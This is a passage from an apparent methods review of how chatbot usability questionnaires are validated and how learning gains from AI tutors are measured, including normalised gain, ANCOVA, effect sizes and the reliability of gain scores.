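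This is a good defence of the scale for the job Brooke gave it. A bank that adds a chatbot to its website could use the SUS to compare how easy customers find the chatbot and the website, provided that similar customers do the same tasks with each. The defence is weaker when the bank is choosing between two chatbots with the same text box and different models behind it. Both will score high on ease. They differ in the quality of their answers, which affects the score only when customers notice a mistake. The bank would have to check separately which chatbot gives customers the correct account balance.

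## Questionnaires written for conversational agents

Several research groups have written questionnaires that cover whether users thought a chatbot understood them, which the System Usability Scale does not measure. The Chatbot Usability Questionnaire and the Bot Usability Scale are short and focus mainly on usability. The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire is much longer and includes social impressions, such as whether the agent seems to have a personality. Researchers can use it for robots and voice assistants as well as chatbots.

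### The Chatbot Usability Questionnaire

In *Usability testing of a healthcare chatbot* (2019), Holmes, Moorhead and colleagues introduced a 16-statement questionnaire. They wrote it to test WeightMentor, a chatbot they had built at Ulster University to help people keep weight off after losing it. The statements come in pairs, with a favourable one followed by an unfavourable one on roughly the same subject.

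| Nos. | Sense of the favourable statement | Sense of the unfavourable statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Its personality was realistic and engaging | It seemed too robotic |
| 3, 4 | It was welcoming at the start | It seemed very unfriendly |
| 5, 6 | It explained what it was for | It gave no sign of its purpose |
| 7, 8 | It was easy to navigate | A user could easily get confused |
| 9, 10 | It understood me | It missed much of what I typed |
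| 11, 12 | Its replies were useful and informative | Its replies were irrelevant |
| 13, 14 | It coped well with mistakes | It could not handle mistakes |
| 15, 16 | It was very easy to use | It was very complex |

The ratings and points work as in the System Usability Scale, with up to 4 points for each statement. The maximum total is 64 points, so the researcher multiplies the total by 100/64 to get a score out of 100.

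The scoring formula that Holmes and colleagues printed uses the wrong constants. It subtracts 5 from the sum of the favourable ratings and subtracts the sum of the unfavourable ones from 25. Those numbers are right for five statements of each kind, but this questionnaire has eight of each, so they should be 8 and 40. With the printed formula, someone who gave the best possible answers would score only 83.2 out of 100. The mistake seems to be only in the printed version, because the reported scores include a 100 and a lowest value of 48.4, which is the correct score for 31 of the 64 possible points. Anyone who copies the printed formula will get scores that are 17 to 19 points too low.

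Thirty healthy adults who tried WeightMentor gave it an average of 84.8 on the System Usability Scale, an A+ grade, and 76.2 on the new questionnaire. People who gave it a higher score on one tended to do so on the other. The System Usability Scale has reference values from hundreds of studies, but the new questionnaire had none, so it was impossible to tell whether 76.2 was good for a chatbot. The lower average therefore does not show that WeightMentor was worse at conversation than at being easy to use.

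The same 30 people talked through their work as they did it, and the researchers counted 53 usability problems in a chatbot that had just earned an A+. They concluded that a study needs 26 people to find nearly all of a chatbot's problems, far more than the five to eight that usability researchers usually recommend. This may be because people type different things to a chatbot and so run into different problems.

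According to Ulster University, the team validated the questionnaire later in 2019 using three chatbots that they agreed were good, average and poor. Twenty-six people used all three and filled in the questionnaire for each, then did the same two weeks later, which produced 156 questionnaires. The three chatbots' scores differed significantly, and people's scores on the two occasions correlated at more than 0.7.

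That is a decent result for stability, but comparing the chatbots was an easy test. People can probably tell a good chatbot from a poor one with almost any sensible set of questions. With only three chatbots, a random ranking would also match the experts' ranking one time in six. Ranking ten fairly good chatbots would be much harder. Ulster University acknowledges that the study was small and recommends comparing more than three chatbots, of different types.

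A factor analysis of the 156 questionnaires produced four factors: personality, user experience, error handling and onboarding (how the chatbot introduces itself). The usual rule of ten respondents per item requires 160 people, but the questionnaires came from 26, each counted six times. Researchers should use the total score and treat the four factors as tentative.

### The Bot Usability Scale

In *The Chatbot Usability Scale*, Borsci, Malizia and colleagues (2021) put more work into choosing the statements. They began with 38 quality attributes that other researchers had proposed as guidelines for chatbot designers, dropped 12, merged or adapted others and added new ones from the literature, ending with 27. Then they asked designers and users how important each attribute was, and kept 17 based on 29 people's answers. With the help of focus groups, they wrote 42 draft statements, which they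 cut to 15 after a pilot test.

The Ulster questionnaire opens with personality, but the other questionnaire omits it because the survey respondents did not rate it important enough to keep. They also rejected enjoyment, breadth of knowledge, taking the initiative and responding to the user's mood. They were judging customer service chatbots, which do not need broad knowledge. Breadth of knowledge is arguably the main attraction of a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, so the scale omits much of what that chatbot's users might praise or complain about. The respondents were also an unusual group, since 27 of the 29 were men.

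Borsci, Schmettow and colleagues (2022), in *A confirmatory factorial analysis of the Chatbot Usability Scale*, then tested the 15 statements in a larger study. They recruited 259 people, of whom 209 completed the study properly. Each person used between five and ten of 26 customer service chatbots, run by organisations such as Lufthansa, HSBC and the Australian tax office. One task was to ask the chatbot of Amtrak, the American railway company, what it costs to store luggage at a station in New York. Participants could stop as soon as they felt able to judge the chatbot, whether or not they had found the answer. They filled in 1,292 questionnaires in English, German, Dutch or Spanish.

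The researchers removed the four statements with the weakest loadings, from 0.62 to 0.66. Cronbach's alpha was 0.90 for the original 15 statements and 0.89 for the remaining 11.

| Factor | Statements in the 11-item version (sense) | Statements removed (sense) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The chatbot function was easy to detect; the chatbot was easy to find | none |
| Quality of functions | Communication was clear; it kept track of context; its replies were easy to understand | It told me at once what information it could give; it felt like an ongoing conversation; it referred to the website when appropriate; it coped when the line of conversation was unclear |
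| Quality of conversation and information | It understood what I wanted and helped me reach my goal; it gave the right amount of information; it gave only what I needed; its replies felt accurate | none |
| Privacy | I believe it informs me of possible privacy issues | none |
| Response time | My wait for a reply was short | none |

The shorter version takes less time and fits the data slightly better on most indices. However, it omits two of the statements most closely related to conversation, which asked whether the exchange felt like a conversation and whether the chatbot coped with confusion. Those qualities were the reason for writing a separate scale. All 11 remaining statements are worded favourably, so people who tend to agree with statements will give higher scores.

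Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 5. Borsci and colleagues label 5 as strong agreement for the 15-item version and as strong disagreement for the 11-item one, so a researcher should check the direction of the scale before combining data. They report the total as a fraction, and the 26 chatbots' averages ranged from about 0.60 to 0.88. Older people gave slightly lower scores, but age explained less than 1% of the variance. A 50-year increase in age would lower the expected score by about 0.045, or 4.5 points out of 100, which is much less than the 14-point gap between older and younger adults in the 2026 review of health care agents.

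### Eleven statements or two

After using each chatbot, participants also answered the UMUX-LITE, which James Lewis and two colleagues published in 2013 for use when there is no time for the System Usability Scale. Its two statements are that the system's capabilities meet the respondent's requirements and that the system is easy to use. Kendall's tau between the two-item and 11-item scores was 0.68.

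To calculate tau, a researcher checks, for every pair of completed questionnaires, whether the one with the higher score on the first scale also has the higher score on the second. Tau is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so a tau of 0.68 means that about 84% of the pairs agree if there are no ties. Tau tends to be lower than the Pearson correlation. If scores follow a bell curve, a tau of 0.68 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.88.

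Borsci and colleagues count this as evidence that their scale is valid, which it is, but it also makes it unclear what the other nine statements add. Random error limits how strongly two questionnaires can correlate. If both have a reliability of 0.89, as these two did in English, the limit is about 0.89. The 11 statements together therefore rank people's experiences in almost the same order as two general ones do. Some of the agreement must come from the same person answering both sets at once, in a shuffled order. Still, a team that wants only one overall score could use the two general statements. The longer scale is worth the extra minute if the team will look at the separate answers, for example to see whether customers who disliked the chatbot thought it gave too much information or misunderstood them.

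In a two-item scale, one awkward translation affects half the score. People who used the Dutch and German versions of the UMUX-LITE gave lower ratings than people who used the English one, and the researchers left both languages out of the comparison. The translations of the Bot Usability Scale showed no significant differences.

### Five factors, four or three

In the 2022 study, the five-factor model came close to the usual standards of fit, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.945 and a root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) of 0.071. Researchers have since disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023 Borsci, Prati and colleagues found the expected structure in an Italian version, with an alpha of 0.92. Two student theses at the University of Twente also supported five factors. *The chatbot usability scale* (Huijsmans, 2022) used the Dutch version, and *Evaluating the Chatbot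 Usability Scale* (Braun, 2023) had 137 participants. But a third thesis, *Conversational agents* (Wermter, 2023), cites newer work by Borsci and Schmettow that found only four. In a Chinese version published in 2026, the statements formed three groups, and the researchers kept privacy and response time as separate single statements.

Rafikova and Voronin (2025), in *Evaluating Chatbot Usability*, gave a Russian version to 207 people, most of whom had used ChatGPT. Alpha was 0.81, and among the 98 people who answered again one to two months later, the two scores correlated at 0.83. They rejected the five-factor model in favour of one with three factors and nine statements, which leaves out privacy and response time. Its fit was acceptable but not good, with a CFI of 0.944 and an RMSEA of 0.079.

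Rafikova and Voronin's rejection of five factors is doubtful. A model's degrees of freedom are the number of variances and covariances among the statements, which is 66 for eleven statements, minus the number of quantities the model estimates. They report 66 degrees of freedom for the five-factor model, which would mean that the software estimated no loadings. A proper test might have given a different result.

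The Russian scale also differs slightly from the original. "It was easy to find the chatbot" makes sense for a chat window in the corner of a shop's website, but not for ChatGPT, where the website is the chatbot. After a discussion with nine psychology students, the researchers changed the two access statements to ask about convenient access and clear functions. They suggest that Russian users care more about the dialogue, and less about privacy, than users elsewhere in Europe. They also mention that their participants rated a different kind of chatbot, which is a simpler explanation because it doesn't assume a difference between nationalities.

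Most of the disagreement is about privacy and response time, which have one statement each, although a factor is supposed to be a group of items. In the five-factor model, each statement has a loading of exactly 1 because the model equates the factor with the answer. Alpha cannot be calculated for a single item, and no factor analysis could show that the privacy statement is a poor measure of privacy.

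A single statement can still be informative. If 40% of customers disagree that the wait was short, the chatbot is probably slow, and the developer can confirm this from the log. Disagreement with the privacy statement, that the chatbot informs the respondent of possible privacy issues, is harder to interpret. Someone might disagree because the chatbot mishandled their data, never mentioned privacy, or had no privacy issues to mention. A researcher would need several statements to tell these reasons apart.

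Borsci and colleagues also tested a nine-item version without the two single statements. It fitted better, with a CFI of 0.970, and had the same alpha of 0.89. They recommend it for early prototypes but prefer the 11-item version for finished chatbots because their interviewees cared about privacy and speed. That is reasonable as long as researchers report the two extra items as individual answers, not as factor scores.

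### The psychometric fallacy

Martin Schmettow, who helped write the Bot Usability Scale, has a more basic objection to how researchers validate such questionnaires. In *The Designometricon*, Schmettow (2026) recalls reviewing a paper about a questionnaire for rating school chairs. The researchers had followed the standard procedure with plenty of participants, but everyone had sat on the same chair. Such data can show whether people answer consistently, but not whether the questionnaire can distinguish a good chair from a bad one.

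Psychologists use alpha and factor analysis to develop tests that compare people, such as personality tests. A chatbot questionnaire is meant to compare chatbots. Schmettow calls it a psychometric fallacy to validate a questionnaire about products only by examining differences between people. Suppose three people rate three chatbots from 0 to 100. Chatbot A answers nearly every question correctly, B about half and C almost none. Validating the questionnaire should include checking whether the ratings distinguish the three chatbots.

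| Person | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 88 | 92 | 90 |
| Ben | 70 | 72 | 68 | 70 |
| Carla | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chatbot's average | 70 | 70 | 70 | |

Ana is easy to please and Carla is not. If each answers every statement accordingly, the questionnaire will have an excellent alpha because it separates Ana from Carla. But every chatbot averages 70, so the scores don't help in choosing between them. A researcher who had tested only chatbot A would have found the same alpha and missed the problem.

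To avoid the fallacy, the researcher averages the answers to each statement over people, so that each chatbot has one row of data, and then checks whether chatbots that score better on one statement also tend to score better on the others. Schmettow calls this the designometric perspective. It requires many chatbots, just as the usual analysis requires many people.

Borsci and colleagues analysed the Bot Usability Scale both ways:

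| Fit index | Analysed by questionnaire | Analysed by chatbot (26) | Usual standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | 0.071 | 0.27 | up to 0.06 good, above 0.10 poor |
| CFI | 0.945 | 0.86 | 0.95 or more |
| SRMR | 0.031 | 0.06 | 0.08 or less |

The analysis by chatbot also produced a negative variance for one statement. Real variances cannot be negative, and such an estimate often results from too little data. The researchers attribute the poor fit to having only 26 chatbots, which is probably too few, since ten per statement would be 110. If so, the data cannot support the five factors either, and nobody yet knows whether chatbots differ on them. Braun had only 22 chatbots, and Huijsmans had too little data to judge.

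The evidence for the total score is better. Twenty-two of the chatbots scored significantly higher than one at the bottom of the range, so the participants as a group distinguished between chatbots, unlike the three people in the example. However, the study had no outside check on whether the higher-scoring chatbots were better, such as a count of how many people found the luggage price. The Ulster team had an outside ranking, but for only three chatbots.

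### The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire

Fitrianie and colleagues wrote their questionnaire because researchers in their field seldom used each other's. They reviewed papers published from 2013 to 2018 at a leading conference on virtual agents, which are computer characters that interact with people. They found 81 studies that used 89 questionnaires, 76% of which appeared in only one paper. The studies claimed to measure 189 constructs, including bonding, friendship, closeness, rapport and intimacy. Readers can't tell which of two agents did better if one team reports increased rapport, another reports increased closeness, and the teams asked different questions.

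More than 100 researchers helped produce a common questionnaire. Volunteers sorted the 189 constructs into groups, and a panel merged the groups into 19 constructs, which cover more than 80% of what the conference studies measured. Eight experts proposed 431 statements. The team cut these to 90 after checking whether other experts matched each statement to the right construct and how crowd workers' answers correlated.

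The questionnaire produces 24 scores because some constructs have several parts. The scores include usability, performance, trust, coherence, likeability, human-like appearance, whether the agent seems to have emotions, and how users think other people see them for using it. In the long version, each score is the average rating of three to six statements, on a scale from −3 to 3. The short version has one statement for each score. The overall result is the sum of the 24 scores and can range from −72 to 72.

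Fitrianie and colleagues advise most researchers to use the full set of statements for the constructs they are studying and the 24-item short version for everything else. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025), a study of a simulated child for training child helpline workers, did this. Its participants rated their engagement, their attitude and two aspects of the child's believability with full sets of statements, and also answered the short version.

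The overall score is an odd measure of a text chatbot. A banking chatbot that gives customers the correct balance loses points because it has no human appearance and shows no emotion, though neither is a fault in a banking tool. The separate scores are more useful, and the researchers recommend publishing them as a chart.

In a test of the questionnaire, 1,066 people watched 30-second videos of someone interacting with one of 29 agents and answered on behalf of the person in the video. The agents included Siri, the toy Furby, the chess computer Deep Blue, the fictional operating system Samantha from the film *Her*, and a few that were not artificial agents, such as a dog, a fish and a zombie. Alpha for the 24 scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.86, with an average of 0.72. It was 0.67 for trust and 0.68 for coherence, slightly below the 0.7 that Bland and Altman considered satisfactory for comparing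 groups. Alpha tends to be lower for short sets of statements.

A factor model containing every construct failed to run properly, probably because it was too complex, so the researchers fitted several smaller models, each with the most closely related constructs. When they repeated this with new people and new agents, the comparative fit index (CFI) ranged from 0.93 to 0.97, which supports the grouping of statements. However, some pairs of constructs correlated at 0.80 or more, so people had trouble telling them apart.

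The researchers also compared the agents with one another, as Schmettow would want. Before the ratings were collected, three experts predicted whether each agent would score low, medium or high on each construct. Across the 29 agents, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.92 for human-like appearance, 0.35 for usability, 0.32 for trust and only 0.10 for coherence. The median correlation was 0.50. Viewers can see in 30 seconds whether a robot looks human, but judging coherence takes a longer conversation. The low correlations could mean that the experts predicted badly or that the viewers saw too little to judge. Either way, the evidence is weakest for some of the scores that matter most to developers of text chatbots.

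### Eliza, ChatGPT and a dog

People who watch a video may judge an agent differently from people who use it. Fitrianie, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing reference points for artificial social agent evaluation*, therefore collected a second set of reference values from users. They first asked 1,296 people which agents they had used, and excluded 43 who did not answer "never" for Xonderfloip, an agent that does not exist. Then 666 people each rated either one of nine artificial agents or a dog, with 64 to 68 people rating each one. Most rated from memory an agent they had used in the previous six months, but those rating Eliza, a chatbot from 1966, used it for five minutes first.

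| Agent | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| A dog | 30 | 32 |
| Copilot | 7 | 13 |
| Bing chatbot | 6 | 9 |
| Bard | 5 | 10 |
| Alexa | 4 | 9 |
| Siri | 3 | 8 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 8 |
| Google Assistant | 0 | 6 |
| Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner) | −6 | 0 |
| Eliza | −30 | −30 |

The dog at the top of the table scores well above the vacuum cleaner at the bottom, as it should on a questionnaire about social experience. The agents in the middle score too close together to rank. In the video data, total scores varied between people with a standard deviation of roughly 20 points. With about 67 people per agent, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to seven points, and only seven points separate Copilot from ChatGPT and Google Assistant.

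ChatGPT's total of 0 means that agreement and disagreement balanced out over 24 scores, several of which concern human likeness or emotion. It doesn't mean that people found ChatGPT useless. ChatGPT was the most widely used agent in the survey, and 89% of people had tried it. The short version of the questionnaire gave it 8 points more than the long one, so scores are comparable only within the same version.

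Eliza's score is probably too high. The researchers kept 68 people and excluded 58 who had exchanged fewer than ten turns with Eliza. Some of those 58 may have given up because they found the program hopeless, and their ratings would have lowered the average.

The choice of reference set can greatly change an agent's ranking. Among the 29 agents in the videos, which include a film character, a long-version score of 0 would fall between the 5th and 10th percentiles, so ChatGPT would rank below about nine in ten of them. Among the agents that people had used themselves, it ranks in the lower half but is close to the other assistants. The two sets differ in which agents they contain as well as in whether people watched or used them, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to watching a video.

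The second set also went out of date quickly. The researchers collected the ratings in November and December 2023 and published them in March 2026. Google has since renamed Bard, and OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times. A team that wants to compare a new chatbot with "ChatGPT" should ask some of its own participants to rate the current version. It will need more people than most chatbot studies recruit. Fitrianie and colleagues estimate from the video data that a study needs 116 people per agent to detect a medium-sized difference on the construct where agents are hardest to tell apart. In the 2026 review of health care agents, the median study of a text agent had 30 participants.

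### Newer scales and one-off questionnaires

The Conversational Agent Scale for User Experience has 34 statements on nine dimensions: practicality, proficiency, humanness, sentiment, robustness, etiquette, personality, anthropomorphism (seeming human) and ease of use. Its developers started with 418 candidate statements on 13 dimensions, drawn from the literature and from interviews with users and experts. Etiquette and robustness are useful additions to the System Usability Scale. Humanness and anthropomorphism are hard to tell apart, and a developer would struggle to know what to change in a chatbot that scored well on one and badly on the other.

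*The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) concerns only the personality of conversational agents. Four experts reviewed the 127 statements in its questionnaire and removed redundant ones, leaving 90, as many as in the whole Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire. The latter leaves out the type of personality an agent has because other questionnaires already measured it. Most of the new statements describe behaviour instead of using adjectives, so that a designer can tell what to change. This is an advantage, and any chatbot questionnaire could do the same.

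Other researchers assemble a questionnaire for one study. The participants in *Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025) rated their rapport with an agent on statements adapted from two earlier sources. Some statements came from a questionnaire inspired by research on conversations between strangers. The others covered social presence and came from a scale that had an alpha of 0.83 in earlier work. That alpha may not hold in the new study, because reliability depends on who answered and what they rated.

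Few studies use the specialised scales, and most of the evaluations in the 2026 review of health care agents used the System Usability Scale. It is short, and it has decades of published scores and a grading system that managers understand. A newer scale lacks most of this until many people have used it, and researchers have little reason to adopt it early. A 90-item form also takes time that participants could spend using the chatbot. The older chatbot scales fit customer service better than general conversation, so the Russian team had to rewrite the item "easy to find the chatbot".

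*The designometric perspective and the psychometric fallacies* cites a review that counted hundreds of new rating scales for user experience, and notes that few had been tested as rigorously as psychologists would test a scale for diagnosing mental illness. With so many weakly tested scales available, it is reasonable for a researcher to choose a familiar one.

Researchers also have little evidence for choosing among the specialised scales, because they have rarely given two of them to the same people. Fitrianie and colleagues have begun comparing their questionnaire with existing ones, and say that the Bot Usability Scale measures similar content. Until such comparisons exist, a team that tries a new scale can add the two statements of the UMUX-LITE with almost no extra effort. It can then check in its own data whether the new scores merely repeat those of the UMUX-LITE, as the Bot Usability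 Scale's nearly did.

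## How learning gains are measured and calculated

To find out whether a chatbot taught its users anything, researchers have to test them. Most give a pre-test before the lesson and a post-test after it. The gain is easy to calculate by subtracting the pre-test score from the post-test score, but it is harder to work out how much of it the chatbot caused and whether the test measures the kind of learning that matters.

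### A study from start to finish

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an hour with an AI tutor raises scores on questions like those in the GRE, an exam that many American graduate schools use in admissions. The researchers invited about 70,000 randomly selected students from the platform Handshake, offered $50 per session, and analysed results from 2,383 people. The sample was self-selected, because people chose whether to spend over two hours on exam questions, and this limits how widely the results apply. Self-selection doesn't invalidate the comparison between groups, which depends on how the researchers assigned people to tutors.

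Each person took a 27-question test of mathematics or verbal reasoning and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, an hour with a human tutor on a video call, or an hour of educational videos unrelated to the exam. The video group was the control. Everyone then took a second test of 27 new questions, each matched to an earlier one in difficulty, format and topic. No tutor saw the second test in advance.

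With random assignment, groups can still differ before the lesson, but only by chance. On the mathematics pre-test, the group later taught by human tutors averaged 45% and the control group averaged 53%.

A second test with different questions may also be harder or easier than the first, which made the before-and-after scores in the meiosis experiment impossible to compare. Northcutt and colleagues wrote two versions of each test and gave about half the students one version first and half the other. If the second version were 5 points harder, the measured gain would be 5 points too low for students who took it last and 5 points too high for those who took it first. These errors cancel out in the average when the two groups are the same size. Among students with human tutors for verbal reasoning, 57 took one version first and only 22 the other, so if the version most students took last were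 5 points harder, the average gain would have come out about 2 points too low. The researchers therefore adjusted for the order of the tests when they compared human and AI tutors.

Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if they stay intact. Northcutt and colleagues excluded 186 AI sessions in which students had hardly used the tutor. Dropping the least engaged people from one group can inflate that group's average gain, but restoring 184 of the sessions changed the average by less than 0.2 points. In a school trial, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), 929 pupils took the pre-test but only 644 took the post-test, and the control group lost 33% of its pupils against 28% in the tutored group. If the pupils who left were mostly the less motivated ones, the remaining control group was unusually motivated, and the trial would understate the tutor's benefit. If stronger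 pupils left, the trial would overstate it.

### What a control group adds

In the GRE experiment, the control group gained 7.8 percentage points without being taught anything about the exam, while the AI-tutored students gained about 14. A researcher who had tested only the tutored students would have credited the tutors with all 14 points. The tutored students' advantage over the control group was 6.15 points, or fewer than two extra correct answers out of 27.

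A second test score can rise without any teaching. People get used to the format and the time limit, and these students had also gone over their mistakes. In a study lasting months, learners also pick things up elsewhere or get older. *Quasi-Experimental Research*, a textbook chapter, describes the same problem in medicine, where people with depression improved by 10 to 15% on average while waiting for treatment.

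Scores can also rise because of regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to average the next time. Suppose a test has an average of 50 and a reliability of 0.8, and a school offers an AI tutor to pupils who scored 30. Some of them are weak and some had a bad day. Their expected score on an equivalent test is 50 − 0.8 × 20 = 34, so the group should gain 4 points on average even if the tutor has no effect. *Regression to the Mean in Pre–Post Testing* explains that this produces a negative relationship between people's first scores and their gains, which can look as if the teaching helped weak students most.

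A randomly assigned control group is subject to these influences too, so subtracting its gain from the treatment group's gain removes their effect. *The Pretest-Posttest Design With No Control Group* (Wuensch, 2022) notes that the methodologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley called the design without a control group "pre-experimental" because it is so weak.

The meaning of a comparison depends on what the control group does. Because the GRE control group watched unrelated videos, the 6.15 points measure tutoring against no preparation. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group working through practice problems alone, so they cannot tell how much of the benefit came from the AI's teaching rather than an hour of practice.

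### Raw and normalised gain

The raw gain is the post-test score minus the pre-test score. A student who goes from 40 to 70 out of 100 has a raw gain of 30 points. The normalised gain divides the raw gain by the largest gain the student could have made:

$$g = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{\text{maximum} - \text{pre}} = \frac{70 - 40}{100 - 40} = 0.5$$

Normalised gain is the fraction of what a pre-test showed a student didn't know that they had learned by the post-test, so a student who learned half of it has a gain of 0.5. *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* (Hake, 1998), a survey of 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students, made this measure popular. The 14 traditional lecture courses averaged 0.23, and the 48 courses in which students discussed problems and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48. Hake called values below 0.3 low and values above 0.7 high.

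Raw and normalised gains can rank two tutors in opposite orders:

| | Tutor A's class | Tutor B's class |
|---|---|---|
| Average before (of 100) | 20 | 70 |
| Average after (of 100) | 50 | 90 |
| Raw gain | 30 | 20 |
| Normalised gain | 30/80 = 0.38 | 20/30 = 0.67 |

Tutor A has the higher raw gain and Tutor B the higher normalised gain. Which measure to use depends on whether a point near the top of the test is harder to earn than one near the bottom, which can't be determined from the scores. The classes also started so far apart that the difference might come from the students. To compare the tutors properly, a researcher would have to randomly assign similar students to each.

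Hake preferred normalised gain because it seemed not to depend on where a class started. Across his 62 courses, its correlation with the average pre-test score was only 0.02, compared with −0.49 for raw gain. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) found a correlation of 0.43 between normalised gain and the average pre-test score across 89 science and mathematics courses. It also compared men and women in 43 courses, and the men had started with higher scores in 41 of them. The men improved more in 33 of the courses by normalised gain, but in only 22 by Cohen's $d$.

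Nissen and colleagues conclude that normalised gain is biased in favour of well-prepared groups. The correlation between preparation and normalised gain does not prove this by itself, because well-prepared classes may really learn more, but it does undermine Hake's reason for using the measure on classes with different starting points.

A class's normalised gain also depends on how the researcher averages. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014), a guide for physics teachers, distinguishes the gain of the class averages from the average of the students' gains. Suppose one student goes from 20 to 60 and another stays at 90. The class average rises from 55 to 75, a normalised gain of 20/45, or 0.44. The students' individual gains are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. Falling scores are a bigger problem because the same loss gives a much larger negative gain to a student who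 started with a high score. A student who drops from 90 to 80 has a normalised gain of −1, while a student who drops from 40 to 30 has −0.17. In Nissen and colleagues' data the two methods agreed closely for most courses, partly because the researchers had already removed suspicious scores.

Work cited in *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum* (Zu, 2026) shows that random error alone can create an apparent relationship between pre-test scores and individual normalised gains, even when everyone learns at the same rate. Zu recommends plotting how a class's total gain is spread over students ranked by pre-test score, because two classes with the same average gain can differ in who improved.

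Some researchers report a percentage gain. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026) gives a gain of 14.2% for a lesson in which the average score rose from 0.76 to 0.87 out of 1. That figure appears to be the rise divided by the pre-test score. The same change is a raw gain of 11 percentage points and a normalised gain of about 0.46.

### Adjusting for the pre-test

In a randomised experiment, most researchers use analysis of covariance (ANCOVA). It compares post-test scores after allowing for what each person's pre-test score would predict. In its simplest form, the model for person $i$ is

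$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + \tau A_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $y$ is the post-test score, $x$ is the pre-test score, and $A$ is 1 for people with the tutor and 0 for the control group. The slope $\beta_1$ is how many extra post-test points go with each extra pre-test point, $\epsilon$ is whatever the model fails to predict, and $\tau$ is the tutor's estimated effect. Northcutt and colleagues added the square of the pre-test score, which allows the relationship to curve.

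The adjusted difference equals the gap between the groups' post-test averages minus the slope times the gap between their pre-test averages. *CircuTutor* (2026), an experiment with 30 people on a tutor for electrical circuits, shows how much the adjustment can matter in a small study:

| Average score (%) | Control group | Tutor group |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-test | 73.3 | 62.2 |
| Post-test | 58.9 | 74.4 |
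| Raw gain | −14.4 | 12.2 |

The tutor group started 11.1 points behind and finished 15.6 points ahead, so its raw gain was 26.7 points larger. ANCOVA adjusts for the starting difference by estimating the slope that relates post-test scores to pre-test scores. With a slope of 0.5, the adjusted difference would be 15.6 + 0.5 × 11.1, or about 21 points. Comparing post-tests alone assumes a slope of 0, and comparing raw gains assumes a slope of 1. The true slope is usually in between, because part of any early lead is luck that will not last. Here the adjusted difference was statistically significant (p = 0.022), though 30 people are too few to estimate its size well.

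Adjusting for pretest scores with ANCOVA can mislead when the groups differed before the study. Suppose an honours class averages 70 on the pretest and an ordinary class averages 50, neither learns anything, and both get the same averages on the posttest. The raw gains are 0, which is correct. But if the slope within each class is 0.6, ANCOVA gives the honours class an advantage of 20 − 0.6 × 20 = 8 points. This happens because ANCOVA assumes that part of the honours class's lead was luck and would fade, when the lead reflects a real difference between the classes.

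*Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve* (Overall, 1989) recommends ANCOVA for randomised groups and raw gains for groups that already differed. It also reports simulations in which first checking that the pre-test difference was not significant did not prevent the error. If a researcher gives a chatbot to one existing class and compares it with another, adjusting the scores cannot fix the design, and raw gains help only if the two classes would have improved equally without the chatbot.

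ANCOVA also avoids the common mistake of judging each group's improvement separately. In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), students who got feedback from educators improved by 0.54 standard deviations and those who got AI feedback by 0.76, but ANCOVA showed no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.34).

That result doesn't show that the two kinds of feedback are equivalent either, despite the title, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. To show equivalence, researchers choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Northcutt and colleagues set the limit at 4.09 points, and their 90% interval for AI minus human tutoring was within it, at −2.18 to 1.03.

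### Which standard deviation

In the school trial, the adjusted averages were 13.95 marks with the AI tutor and 11.39 without, a difference of 2.56 marks. The reported effect size of 0.33 implies a standard deviation of nearly 8 marks.

Researchers must choose which standard deviation to divide by when calculating an effect size. In the GRE experiment, the standard deviation was about 20 points for pre-test scores and about 16 for gains. The tutors' 6.15-point advantage over the control group is therefore 0.30 standard deviations of scores, or 0.38 of gains. Dividing the tutored group's 14-point gain by 20 would give 0.7, more than twice the 0.30 calculated from the comparison with the control group. An effect size calculated from one group before and after teaching is usually not comparable with one calculated between two groups.

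### The reliability of a gain

A gain contains the random error of two tests. If both tests have the same variance and their errors are unrelated, the reliability of the difference is

$$r_D = \frac{\bar{r} - r_{xy}}{1 - r_{xy}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reliability of the two tests and $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between pre-test and post-test scores. With reliabilities of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6, the result is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Two fairly good tests give a gain score in which half the variance is error.

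This happens because subtraction removes what the two scores share, mostly stable knowledge, but keeps the errors of both. If each test has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 is true-score variance, and the covariance between the tests is 0.6, the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8. The true part is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4, and the other 0.4 is error. On tests with a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error in one student's gain would be nearly 13 points, about as large as the average gain of the tutored students in the GRE experiment. Such a gain is too imprecise for a teacher to decide whether a particular student benefited.

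Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, argue that textbooks exaggerate the unreliability of gain scores by assuming that the pre-test and post-test have equal variances. When the two tests are equally reliable, this assumption gives the lowest reliability for the gain. The variances may be unequal because students who all know little before a course can differ widely after it. If the post-test standard deviation is twice that of the pre-test, the same reliabilities and correlation give a gain-score reliability of 0.62 instead of 0.5. Errors on the two tests may also be positively correlated, especially when the tests are close together, and the formula then underestimates the reliability. Even after accounting for these points, most individual gains remain imprecise.

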